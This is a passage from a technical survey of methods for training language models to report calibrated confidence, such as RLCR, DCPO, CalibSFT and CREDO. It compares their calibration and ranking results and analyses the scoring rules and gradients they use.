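With Self-REF, a system using Llama 3 8B as the small model had to send 39% of the questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, to Llama 3 70B to match the larger model's accuracy. It had to send 90% when confidence was read from the answer's token probabilities after fine-tuning, and 100% when the model wrote out its confidence. On three other question sets, Self-REF had to send between 40% and 65%. Its advantage shrank on unfamiliar questions, and it had to send 70% of the MMLU questions after training on a different question set.

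These rates depend on the small model's accuracy as well as its confidence, since fine-tuning changed both. The calibration figures are less helpful because they are inconsistent under the usual definitions. On mathematics problems, Chuang and colleagues report an ECE of 0.019 and a Brier score of 0.400 for the same confidences, but well-calibrated confidences have a Brier score of about 0.25 at most.

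Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained something close to P(True). They showed the model a question and its answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and fine-tuned it to reply with one token for "no" and another for "yes". They used about 20,000 graded answers, but training on 1,000 worked almost as well.

Keeping the model close to its original behaviour helped, as in the medical study. A penalty on changes to its answer probabilities lowered the average ECE over six models from 0.299 to 0.108, while AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716.

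Kapoor and colleagues also tested the trained readout on 62 programming problems, although its training data contained no programming. Its ranking of answers by confidence transferred better than its probabilities did. For three models, AUROC rose by 0.19 to 0.23 over an untrained readout. Calibration improved for Mistral 7B, where ECE fell from 0.702 to 0.214, but got slightly worse for the other two.

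In a further experiment, the researchers kept the grades but replaced the model's answers with incorrect ones. The readout still worked fairly well, so it partly learns which questions are hard. It did better with the real answers, so it also learns to judge them. In another experiment, Mistral 7B predicted whether Llama 2 7B was right better than Llama 2 7B did itself. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that Llama trained with ConfTuner judged GPT-4o's answers with an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. These confidence estimates therefore do not seem to rely on a model's access to its own internal state.

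A trained yes-or-no readout would have been a natural comparison for ConfTuner, since both learn from the same grades by exact gradients, but Li and colleagues compared ConfTuner only with the untrained version.

### Cross-entropy with a better target

Training on a written number with ordinary cross-entropy can also work very well if the number is a good estimate of confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took their targets from a probe. This is a linear classifier that reads one of the model's hidden states just before the answer and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. They sampled responses from a reasoning model, replaced the confidence in each response with the probe's estimate, and fine-tuned the base model on the edited text.

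With Qwen3 14B, ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on average across three other factual question sets. Labelling all the responses to a question with their average probe score lowered the three-set average to 0.099. Training on the unedited responses left the model nearly as miscalibrated as before.

The loss in this method does not account for the distance between numbers, and each response has a single target number. The results aren't directly comparable with ConfTuner's, because the models and most of the questions differ, but they show that strong calibration does not require an expected-score loss. Xi and colleagues also found that, with the same loss, targets from the probe gave better calibration than measured success rates, although the success rates estimated accuracy better. They suggest that the success rates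 contain variation that the model's hidden state does not encode, so the model can only memorize it.

Training on the confidence distribution is also harder with reasoning models, which may write "my confidence is around 85%" in the middle of their reasoning before stating a final confidence. ConfTuner's loss applies only to the final number, so training can lower that number to 40% while the reasoning still contains the 85%. Xi and colleagues changed both numbers in the training text and discarded responses whose wording no longer matched the numbers.

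## Reinforcement learning on the written number

Reinforcement learning rewards the complete response, so unlike ConfTuner's loss, a single reward can train the reasoning, the answer and the confidence. In RLCR, the model reasons, gives an answer, analyzes what might be wrong with it, and ends with a confidence between 0 and 1.

### The guarantee behind RLCR

RLCR's reward, $y-(\hat v-y)^2$, combines correctness and calibration, which could conflict. If the Brier penalty is used alone, a model can easily minimize it by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues used only the penalty to train a model that RLVR had already trained to answer well, the model soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

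They prove that the correctness term removes this incentive. If an answer is correct with probability $p$ and the model honestly reports $p$, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

which rises with $p$. The best response is therefore the answer most likely to be correct, together with its true probability.

The proof extends to other proper scoring rules. Suppose the reward is $\kappa y - S(\hat v, y)$, where $\kappa$ is the bonus for a correct answer. An honest model then prefers the likelier of two answers whenever

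$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \kappa \quad\text{for every } p$$

For the Brier penalty, the left side is $1-2p$, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is enough. With a bonus of 1, an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success gets a lower reward on average than a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0.

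Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give the invalid answer −1. With the logarithmic score, it learned to answer −1 with a confidence of 0 nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy. With the Brier penalty, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, training with the logarithmic score did not lead to this degenerate solution, and accuracy was only slightly lower than with RLCR (59.5% against 62.1%).

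### Results in and out of domain

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two necessary passages from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model had good reason to be uncertain about some questions. The table compares RLCR with RLVR and with a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier trained with the log loss to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were correct.

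| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other question sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR did better than the classifier on both calibration and ranking, especially on unfamiliar questions, even though the classifier learned from exact gradients and outputs a probability directly. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient type, because RLCR also writes an analysis before its number and trains on its own answers, which change during training. In a second experiment, on mathematics, both had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

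Damani and colleagues closed that gap by briefly fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning on 500 analyses written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which raised RLCR's AUROC on mathematics to 0.78. But accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, mostly because the model found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

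Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, use a reward of $2\hat v-\hat v^2$ for a correct answer and $-\hat v^2$ for a wrong one, which is RLCR's reward with the square multiplied out. On factual questions, it lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, and the share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. They also used the network's activations to estimate the probability of each confidence digit. Before training, high digits had most of the probability whether the answer was right or wrong. Training raised the probability of low digits when the answer was wrong, which shows that a reward on one written value can change the whole confidence distribution.

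### Rewarding Doubt

Another way to remove the incentive for wrong answers is to leave the answer out of training. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) have the model answer first, then hold that answer fixed and reward only the confidence that follows. This lets them use the logarithmic score without a correctness term. The model reports its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and they score 0 and 10 as 0.001 and 0.999 to keep the result finite.

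This reward penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Before rescaling, a wrong answer scores −6.9 with a confidence of 10 and −2.3 with a confidence of 9. Writing 10 instead of 9 therefore raises the expected reward only if the answer is at least 97.8% likely to be correct. Under the Brier penalty, the threshold would be 95%.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA with proximal policy optimization and also tested it on medical exam questions (MedQA) and everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA). The probe in the table is a small network trained to predict correctness from the model's hidden states.

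| Method | TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | MedQA: ECE | AUROC | CommonsenseQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.346 | 0.586 | 0.448 | 0.508 | 0.282 | 0.543 |
| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 | 0.210 | 0.551 | 0.482 | 0.537 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 0.115 | 0.665 | 0.293 | 0.639 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63%, as expected when the reward does not depend on the choice of answer. Rewarding Doubt also transferred better than the probe. On TriviaQA itself, the probe was better calibrated on all four other models that Bani-Harouni and colleagues tried, while Rewarding Doubt had the higher AUROC on three of them. However, the two methods scored different answers because the probe's prompt didn't ask for a confidence.

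Each training run took seven days on one GPU. ConfTuner took four minutes on four GPUs, though it used only 2,000 questions and generated its answers in advance.

### DCPO and the cost in accuracy

DCPO trains the answer and the confidence in the same run but rewards them separately. The model writes a special marker between the two. For each group of responses, Ma and colleagues compute one advantage from correctness, which they apply only to the answer tokens, and another from the confidence penalty, which they apply only to the confidence tokens.

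They justify this by arguing that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict. If correct responses tend to have higher confidence, making them more frequent also raises the model's average confidence. But an overconfident model needs lower average confidence, so improving accuracy seems to work against calibration.

But the derivation treats accuracy as fixed while confidence changes. Suppose a model reports 0.9 confidence on correct answers and 0.8 on wrong ones, and is right half the time. Its average confidence is 0.85, which is 0.35 too high. If its accuracy rises to 0.6, its average confidence rises only to 0.86, and the gap shrinks to 0.26. Because confidence lies between 0 and 1, this effect can never raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy. The stronger reason for separate rewards, given in the section on gradients, is that a shared reward makes the confidence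 update much noisier.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics and averaged the results over five benchmarks:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| RLVR | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate advantages | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Ma and colleagues argue that RLCR loses accuracy, citing the AIME 2024 competition problems, of which RLCR solved 32.8% and RLVR 40.0%. Over all five benchmarks, however, RLCR was less than one point below RLVR. RLVR reached 60.4% when they took its confidence from token probabilities instead of a written number, which would make the gap about four points. They also cite LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, of which RLCR solved 26.7%, RLVR 32.0% and DCPO 31.4%.

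Other experiments show little or no such loss of accuracy. Damani and colleagues found a difference of 0.9 points on HotpotQA and 0.2 on mathematics. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, also on Qwen3 8B and mathematics, RLCR answered 65.3% of the questions correctly, DCPO 64.7% and RLVR 64.2%. Separate rewards may well make training more reliable, but it isn't established that a shared reward generally reduces accuracy.

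### What training on the written number offers

The model can analyze its uncertainty before it gives a number, which improves calibration somewhat. When Damani and colleagues told the trained RLCR model to skip its analysis, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the other question sets, while responses became about 55% shorter on HotpotQA and 40% shorter on the others. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement comes from the reward. A method that scores the distribution could have this advantage too, because it can use an exact gradient for the number and still train the analysis by reinforcement learning.

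Anyone can also read the same number that the reward scored, and a program can act on it without access to the model's probabilities. Guo and colleagues use low written confidence to trigger a search for more evidence. An application that needs finer confidence values can sample several analyses of one answer and average their numbers. Damani and colleagues found that this improved the Brier score only modestly, because the numbers for one answer usually agreed closely.

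The reward doesn't need a derivative or a complete list of confidence levels. It can come from a human grader or another model, or depend on the ranking of a whole batch of answers. The confidence can also be a word. Wang and colleagues trained RLCR with "low", "medium" and "high", which they scored as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

### Better calibration without better ranking

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that these methods made Qwen3 8B less overconfident on average but worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. They trained the model with RLCR, DCPO and CoCA, a method in which the model states its confidence before it answers. In all three runs, ECE fell during training from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, while AUROC fell from between 0.71 and 0.74 to between 0.64 and 0.68.

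Eight responses to the same question contained at most 5.3 different confidence values on average. That alone is not very restrictive, but the trained models also reused the same few values across questions. RLCR's three most frequent values made up 68% of its reports on mathematical benchmarks, and DCPO's single most frequent value made up 59%. RLCR's accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a concentrated starting distribution, which produces weak gradients and would do so even if the gradient were computed exactly.

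The training curves make the problem look worse than the final results do. On the mathematical benchmarks, RLCR's AUROC was 0.824, compared with 0.719 for the untrained model. The curves may look worse because these runs discard questions that the model always or never answers correctly. If the curves come from the remaining training questions, they leave out the questions that are easiest to tell apart.

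Damani and colleagues' results also conflict with this picture. Their RLCR model used the full range of confidences on HotpotQA, with many between 0.4 and 0.8. The starting model may explain the difference, since they began with a base model, while Qwen3 8B had already gone through extensive post-training. When they trained Qwen3 8B themselves, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.34 to 0.23 and its AUROC reached only 0.58.

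### CalibSFT: a broader start for reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues address this problem by changing the starting distribution and leaving the reward as it is. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tune the model with cross-entropy on the balanced targets described earlier, which average each answer's outcome with the question's success rate. They call this step CalibSFT. They draw 349 responses for each of 100 target values from the responses to about 37,000 mathematics questions. All of these responses train the confidence, but only the correct ones train the reasoning and the answer, so the model learns to give wrong answers lower confidence without learning to produce them.

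The loss gives equal weight to the short confidence statement and the long reasoning. When the researchers trained only the confidence, the model's accuracy fell to 43.6%, compared with 58.5% for the full method.

In a smaller experiment, training on an equal mixture of outcomes and success rates also gave a higher AUROC on the mathematical benchmarks (0.797) than training on success rates alone (0.733) or outcomes alone (0.681). The poor result for outcomes alone fits the earlier calculation, in which cross-entropy with binary labels leads the model to write only 0 or 1.

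They then ran five reinforcement learning methods from the original Qwen3 8B and from the fine-tuned model. The fifth, C3RL, uses a scale from 0 to 9. For Rewarding Doubt, both runs started from a model already trained with RLVR. Each table cell gives the average result over eight benchmarks, first without CalibSFT and then with it.

| Method | Mathematics: ECE | AUROC | General questions: ECE | AUROC |
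|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.824 → 0.863 | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.694 → 0.713 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.811 → 0.870 | 0.240 → 0.189 | 0.699 → 0.739 |
| CoCA | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.807 → 0.856 | 0.241 → 0.189 | 0.668 → 0.712 |
| DCPO | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.782 → 0.851 | 0.324 → 0.173 | 0.681 → 0.728 |
| C3RL | 0.281 → 0.144 | 0.684 → 0.797 | 0.480 → 0.174 | 0.622 → 0.630 |

Every average improved, including accuracy, which rose by one to two points. ECE fell in 61 of the 80 combinations of method and benchmark. In one of the exceptions, DCPO on the reading test DROP, ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.136 while AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.76. DCPO's earlier confidence reports had clustered near its accuracy of 83%, which kept its ECE low but did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

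CalibSFT alone is not enough, since it lowered AUROC on the general questions to 0.61. Reinforcement learning then raised AUROC above 0.71 for four of the five methods, even though it also used only mathematics questions. Supervised training seems to give the model a range of confidence values, which reinforcement learning seems to teach it to use on unfamiliar questions.

The broader range of confidence values lasted through reinforcement learning. On mathematics, RLCR's three most frequent values fell from 68% to 21% of its reports. With a statistical guarantee that at most 10% of accepted answers are wrong, a program that rejects uncertain answers could accept 31% of RLCR's answers without CalibSFT and 63% with it.

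Wang and colleagues also computed an expected confidence from the probabilities of the first decimal digit. For RLCR without CalibSFT, this raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.824 to 0.836, but ECE worsened slightly, from 0.145 to 0.150. After CalibSFT, the written number alone reached an AUROC of 0.863 and an ECE of 0.086. Broadening the starting distribution therefore helped more than changing the readout, and much of the ranking problem can be fixed while still training on sampled values. Computing the expected confidence after CalibSFT raised AUROC further, to 0.877.

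Whether the broader range causes the improvement is less certain, because CalibSFT also gives reinforcement learning a model that is already better calibrated. The researchers compared balanced with unbalanced training responses only before reinforcement learning, where the unbalanced version ranked answers slightly better (0.817 against 0.799) despite using far fewer values. The method also takes more compute. Collecting the responses took about 147 GPU-hours, compared with 127 for a full RLCR run, and the comparison doesn't include RLCR with equal compute. However, the responses can be reused for several training runs, and a version with ten responses per question needs only 32 GPU-hours.

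### Self-distillation from hidden states

Xi and colleagues' method, described earlier, corrects the written number without reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the model on a probe's estimates. The probe reads the model's hidden states, which contain a much better estimate than the one the model writes. On EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions, Qwen3 14B's written confidence had an ECE of 0.529 and an AUROC of 0.812. On the same responses, the probe had an ECE of 0.014 and an AUROC of 0.913, although it was trained only on TriviaQA. Fine-tuning on the probe's estimates avoids the search for good confidence values because every training response already contains one.

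To keep the wording consistent with the new numbers, Xi and colleagues sample 20 responses to each question and have another language model rate how well each one fits its new confidence. They go through the responses in order of how close their probe scores are to the question's average and keep the first one with the top rating.

The probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer. Among responses to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen3 14B, and choosing the response with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote. In CalibSFT's targets, by contrast, a correct response always has a confidence 0.5 higher than a wrong response to the same question.

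## A direct comparison inside reinforcement learning: CREDO

CalibSFT changes where reinforcement learning starts but not the readout or the gradient. In September 2026, Fan and colleagues introduced CREDO, which keeps the starting point and changes the other two. It reads confidence from the output distribution and trains it by differentiation, while reinforcement learning trains the answer. They also tested versions that change only the readout or only the way confidence is trained, so their study comes closer to isolating the effect of each change than the studies discussed so far.

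### How CREDO works

After its solution and its analysis of possible errors, the model writes one of the two reserved tokens. The prompt tells it to write the "high" token if the answer is more likely right than wrong, and the "low" token otherwise. Both tokens are new to the vocabulary, and their embeddings start as copies of those for the ordinary words "high" and "low". The confidence $c$ is the "high" token's share of the two tokens' combined probability, so a written "high" can stand for 0.55 or 0.99.

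The squared loss on $c$ has a weight $\alpha$ of 0.03 in the total loss, and its target $t$ is the average of the outcome and the success rate over eight responses. As in DCPO, the parts of a response have separate rewards. The solution's reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 0.5 for the right format. The analysis's reward rises as $c$ gets closer to $t$.

The last component uses confidence to train the answer. CREDO multiplies the solution's advantage by a weight that grows with the gap $\lvert y-c\rvert$ between correctness and confidence. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.2 has a gap of 0.8, so it gets a larger weight than a correct answer with a confidence of 0.9. A wrong answer with high confidence also gets a larger weight. The weights average 1 within each group before CREDO clips them to between 0.5 and 2, and a coefficient $\kappa$ sets how strongly the gap affects them.

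### Results on mathematics and code

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 9,500 mathematics problems and, separately, on 9,500 programming problems. They ran each method with three random seeds and tested it on seven sets of mathematics problems and four of programming problems. The baselines use the same format, except that the model writes a decimal number. One baseline, labelled GRPO here, rewards only correct answers.

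In table cells with an arrow, the first result is for the sampled written number and the second is for the expected confidence, computed from the digit probabilities.

| Method | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Code: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44% | 0.472 → 0.442 | 0.644 → 0.765 | 46% | 0.418 → 0.389 | 0.690 → 0.782 |
| GRPO | 71% | 0.199 → 0.192 | 0.775 → 0.864 | 58% | 0.182 → 0.155 | 0.753 → 0.833 |
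| RLCR | 68% | 0.159 → 0.163 | 0.831 → 0.852 | 55% | 0.075 → 0.080 | 0.815 → 0.818 |
| DCPO | 72% | 0.217 → 0.188 | 0.848 → 0.858 | 58% | 0.153 → 0.152 | 0.776 → 0.849 |
| CREDO | 75% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 60% | 0.064 | 0.850 |

CREDO had the best average in every column, but its lead was much clearer in mathematics than in code. In mathematics its Brier score was 0.086, about half of RLCR's 0.171. In code its score was 0.127 and RLCR's was 0.146, and the two methods' ECE differed by less than the variation between CREDO's seeds.

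The averages count each test set equally, although three of the seven mathematics sets are AIME competitions with 30 problems each. On those three, CREDO's ECE averages 0.143 and RLCR's 0.269. On the other four, which contain over 90% of the problems, CREDO averages 0.074 and RLCR 0.077. So nearly all of CREDO's calibration advantage over RLCR comes from the hardest problems, where overconfidence is worst. CREDO's ranking advantage is broader, since it has the highest AUROC on all seven sets.

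CREDO was also better calibrated than RLCR overall when Fan and colleagues tested each model on the domain it was not trained on. After training on mathematics, CREDO's ECE on code was 0.138, compared with 0.228 for RLCR. After training on code, its average ECE on mathematics was 0.117, compared with 0.170 for RLCR. But on the test problems from DeepScaleR, the source of the mathematics training data, the code-trained CREDO model had an ECE of 0.127, compared with 0.034 for RLCR, and its calibration varied a lot from seed to seed.

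CREDO again led on every measure with smaller Qwen3 models, which were tested on mathematics with one seed. How large its lead in ranking was depends on how the baselines' confidence is read. At 4 billion parameters, CREDO's AUROC was 0.884, while DCPO's was 0.797 with the written number and 0.871 with the expected confidence.

### Usable thresholds

In mathematics, CREDO produced 372 different confidence values, each usable as a threshold, compared with 22 for DCPO, 21 for GRPO and 15 for RLCR. In code, it produced 932, compared with 10 to 17 for the trained baselines. Each model gave several thousand answers, so many of CREDO's answers still share a confidence value, possibly because the models run in a 16-bit number format that rounds the logits.

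In code, DCPO gives half of its answers its highest confidence value, and about 86% of those are correct. Since about 54% of all its answers are correct, about 12% of the pairs of one correct and one wrong answer are tied at this value. Breaking these ties perfectly could therefore add about six points to an AUROC computed over all the answers together.

When a program accepts the most confident half of each model's mathematics answers, 98.6% of CREDO's are correct, compared with 95.8% of DCPO's. When it accepts the most confident 80%, 96.2% of CREDO's and 94.1% of DCPO's are correct. In code, CREDO's advantage at 80% is only 0.7 percentage points (68.6% against 67.9%).

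Fan and colleagues also averaged the error rate among accepted answers over all possible shares of answers accepted. In mathematics, this average was 2.6% for CREDO and 5.0% for DCPO. Part of the difference reflects CREDO's higher accuracy. They joined the points between thresholds with straight lines, which favours methods with few distinct confidence values, so this choice does not explain CREDO's lower average. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the way these gaps are filled can by itself move a method based on repeated sampling from worst to best.

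### Changing only the readout

The arrows in the table show the effect of the readout without further training. In mathematics, GRPO's AUROC rises from 0.775 to 0.864, more than half of the way to CREDO's. In code, DCPO's AUROC rises from 0.776 to 0.849, which equals CREDO's. Part of these gains comes from removing sampling noise.

When the expected confidence replaces the written number, GRPO ranks mathematics answers as well as RLCR and DCPO do, even though its reward did not depend on confidence. The calibration rewards therefore seem to have added little to the ranking already present in the digit probabilities. RLCR's reward did bring confidence closer to accuracy, and its ECE remained the lowest of the three.

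Changing the readout hardly affects calibration, because it leaves a model's average confidence nearly unchanged. When a model is overconfident almost everywhere, its ECE is mostly the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy.

### The two-by-two test

CREDO differs from RLCR and DCPO in both the readout and the training path. To separate the effects of these two differences, Fan and colleagues trained two hybrids. One keeps CREDO's regression but applies it to the expected value of written digits instead of the two tokens. The other keeps the two tokens but trains them only through the reward. They also trained an ordinary GRPO model with a separate classifier head, attached where the readout would be, that learns to predict from each response whether its answer is correct. The table shows results for a single seed.

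| Readout | How confidence is trained | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Code: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number (RLCR) | Reward | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 | 0.070 | 0.820 |
| Written number (DCPO) | Reward | 71.5% | 0.222 | 0.846 | 0.180 | 0.747 |
| Expected value of digits | Regression | 67.6% | 0.251 | 0.671 | 0.180 | 0.724 |
| Two tokens | Reward only | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.869 | 0.187 | 0.818 |
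| Two tokens (CREDO) | Regression | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 | 0.052 | 0.869 |
| Separate head on GRPO | Cross-entropy on outcomes | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 | 0.125 | 0.832 |

The result for the digits is evidence against the claim that training on the distribution is enough. That model had an exact gradient and a continuous readout, but it ranked answers worse than RLCR and DCPO did with sampled numbers. It also did worse than plain GRPO, which has no confidence training. On the same seed, plain GRPO's expected confidence had an AUROC of 0.886 and an ECE of 0.170 in mathematics.

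Fan and colleagues explain that the digit distribution "provides a weaker training signal". Something like this is plausible, because the expected value responds to changes in the logits in proportion to the variance of the distribution. If the digit distribution puts probability 0.8 on the level 0.9 and 0.2 on the level 0.8, its mean is 0.88 and its variance is 0.0016. A two-token readout with the same confidence of 0.88 has a variance of $0.88 \times 0.12 \approx 0.106$, so the same loss weight acts about 66 times as strongly on it. But a weak signal should have left the ranking near GRPO's 0.886, so it doesn't explain a fall to 0.671.

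The digit formula may have caused some of the damage. It uses the probabilities of the first decimal digit given the whole number the model actually wrote. Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.4, and would follow "0." with a 9. If it writes 0.9, the formula gives $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.96$. If it writes 1.0, the digit after the point is almost certainly 0, and the formula gives only 0.6. The same model state can therefore produce two different confidences, and regression trains on both. GRPO's digits have the same flaw and still rank well, so training would have had to make the flaw worse for it to explain the damage.

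The failure occurred in both domains, so it is unlikely to be the result of a single unlucky run. But it doesn't show that digits can't work. ConfTuner trained digits successfully with exact gradients, though it used the expected-score loss and fixed answers. Trying that loss in CREDO, with a loss weight tuned for digits, would show whether the problem is the digits or this way of training them.

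It is hard to conclude from the other hybrid that exact gradients beat sampled ones, because sampling does not estimate the gradient of CREDO's squared loss under either possible reward. If the reward depends on $c$, it is the same whether the model then writes "high" or "low", because the text before the token determines $c$. The sampled updates to the two tokens' logits therefore average to zero. If the reward instead scores the written token as 1 or 0, its average is the improper score that favours extreme reports.

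When Fan and colleagues set the regression weight to zero, the result in mathematics was nearly the same, with an ECE of 0.241 and an AUROC of 0.880. This suggests that the reward barely trained the readout. A fair test of sampling would need a reward that includes the probability of the sampled token. The reward in *Narrow Decision Models* does this, and its gradient is correct on average.

The separate head performs surprisingly well for such a simple method. In mathematics, it achieves 85% of CREDO's reduction in ECE relative to GRPO's written number, and 73% of the gain in AUROC. Its calibration is clearly worse in code. The head learns from single outcomes and doesn't affect the answers, so most of CREDO's benefit in mathematics is available without changing how the model states its confidence.

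### Extra components and sensitive settings

CREDO's higher accuracy depends on the weighting of surprising outcomes. Without it, accuracy in mathematics falls from 75.3% to 72.1%, about the same as DCPO's, while ECE rises to 0.122 and AUROC falls to 0.904. These figures are a fairer measure of the readout and its regression, because the baselines have no such weighting. The AUROC is still well above the 0.855 for RLCR and 0.852 for DCPO on the same seed, even when those methods use the expected confidence.

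Adding the weighting to the baselines raised RLCR's accuracy from 68.2% to 70.1% and left DCPO's at about 71.5%. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of different written confidences, which gives many responses the same weight. But DCPO's accuracy fell to 69.0% when they computed the weights from the expected confidence, which varies continuously, so the small number of values can't be the whole explanation.

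The written analysis had little effect on calibration. Removing it left ECE at 0.096 in mathematics and 0.048 in code, but lowered accuracy by 4.4 and 2.7 points.

These differences in accuracy are hard to interpret, because small changes to the settings have effects of the same size. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.03 to 0.01 reduces accuracy in mathematics to 71.5%, and raising it to 0.05 reduces accuracy to 70.8%. For all three coefficients, the value chosen in each domain also gave the highest test accuracy on this seed. This favours the full CREDO method over the hybrids, which used the same settings.

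Calibration and ranking are less sensitive to $\alpha$. Across the positive values that Fan and colleagues tried, ECE in mathematics ranged from 0.089 to 0.123 and AUROC from 0.910 to 0.933. The two failed hybrids scored far outside these ranges. The separate head's ECE of 0.106 is within the first range and its AUROC of 0.902 is just below the second, so a single seed can't establish that CREDO is better than the head in mathematics.

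The target mixture also mattered little. When CREDO used the outcome alone, its ECE was 0.101 in mathematics and 0.034 in code, compared with 0.094 and 0.052 for the equal mixture, although Ma and colleagues object that single outcomes are noisy targets and push the model toward overly sharp probabilities. With the group's success rate alone, AUROC in mathematics was still 0.918. Much of the ranking therefore seems to depend on recognizing hard questions, as in the studies of trained readouts and probes.

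All of these runs use Qwen3 models, and none of the baselines starts from a broader confidence distribution. This may matter because CREDO changes the starting point as well as the readout. Its new tokens start without a learned tendency toward 0.9 or 0.95. When Wang and colleagues changed only the starting point of DCPO, also with Qwen3 8B, its ECE on MinervaMath fell from 0.291 to 0.088 and its AUROC rose from 0.636 to 0.760. The same kind of change to RLCR on Google's small Gemma 4 E2B model reduced average ECE over six test sets from 0.234 to 0.125. Comparing CREDO with baselines that start from CalibSFT would show how much of its advantage remains.

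### Other losses on output probabilities in reinforcement learning

Work on classification has used the same combination of reinforcement learning for the text and a differentiable loss for one position. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) studies models that reason and then give their decision as a single token, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe". It uses the probability of that token as the confidence instead of asking the model to state one.

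This probability starts out almost useless as a measure of confidence. CREDO sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models, and the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to 99.9% of them. It then replaced a response's reasoning with reasoning from another example that supported a different decision. The decision changed in at least 92% of cases, and the new token again had a probability close to 1. The token merely states the conclusion that the reasoning has already reached. A reward can't select responses with moderate confidence because the models hardly ever produce any.

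Their remedy excludes the decision token from the GRPO update and trains it with cross-entropy. If the decision is right, the target is that decision. If it is wrong, the target gives every option the same probability. They trained on 500 examples per task and report these results for Qwen3 8B, with fine-tuning on the decision token alone, without reasoning, for comparison:

| Test set | GRPO: accuracy | ECE | GRPO with cross-entropy: accuracy | ECE | Fine-tuning: accuracy | ECE |
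|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 83.8% | 0.148 | 82.4% | 0.106 | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| OpenBookQA (not trained on) | 94.4% | 0.049 | 95.6% | 0.018 | 91.8% | 0.043 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.8% | 0.107 | 88.5% | 0.071 | 88.1% | 0.039 |
| XSTest (not trained on) | 86.2% | 0.135 | 88.7% | 0.064 | 86.8% | 0.068 |

ECE fell for all three model sizes on all four datasets, usually with little change in accuracy. The largest drop in accuracy was 2.7 points, for the 4-billion-parameter model on CommonsenseQA.

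The loss stops short of full calibration by design. Yaldiz and colleagues don't want the chosen option to become less likely than another, since the decision would then contradict the reasoning. But with $K$ options and a true chance $\eta$ of being right, the optimal probability of the chosen option is

$$\eta + \frac{1-\eta}{K}$$

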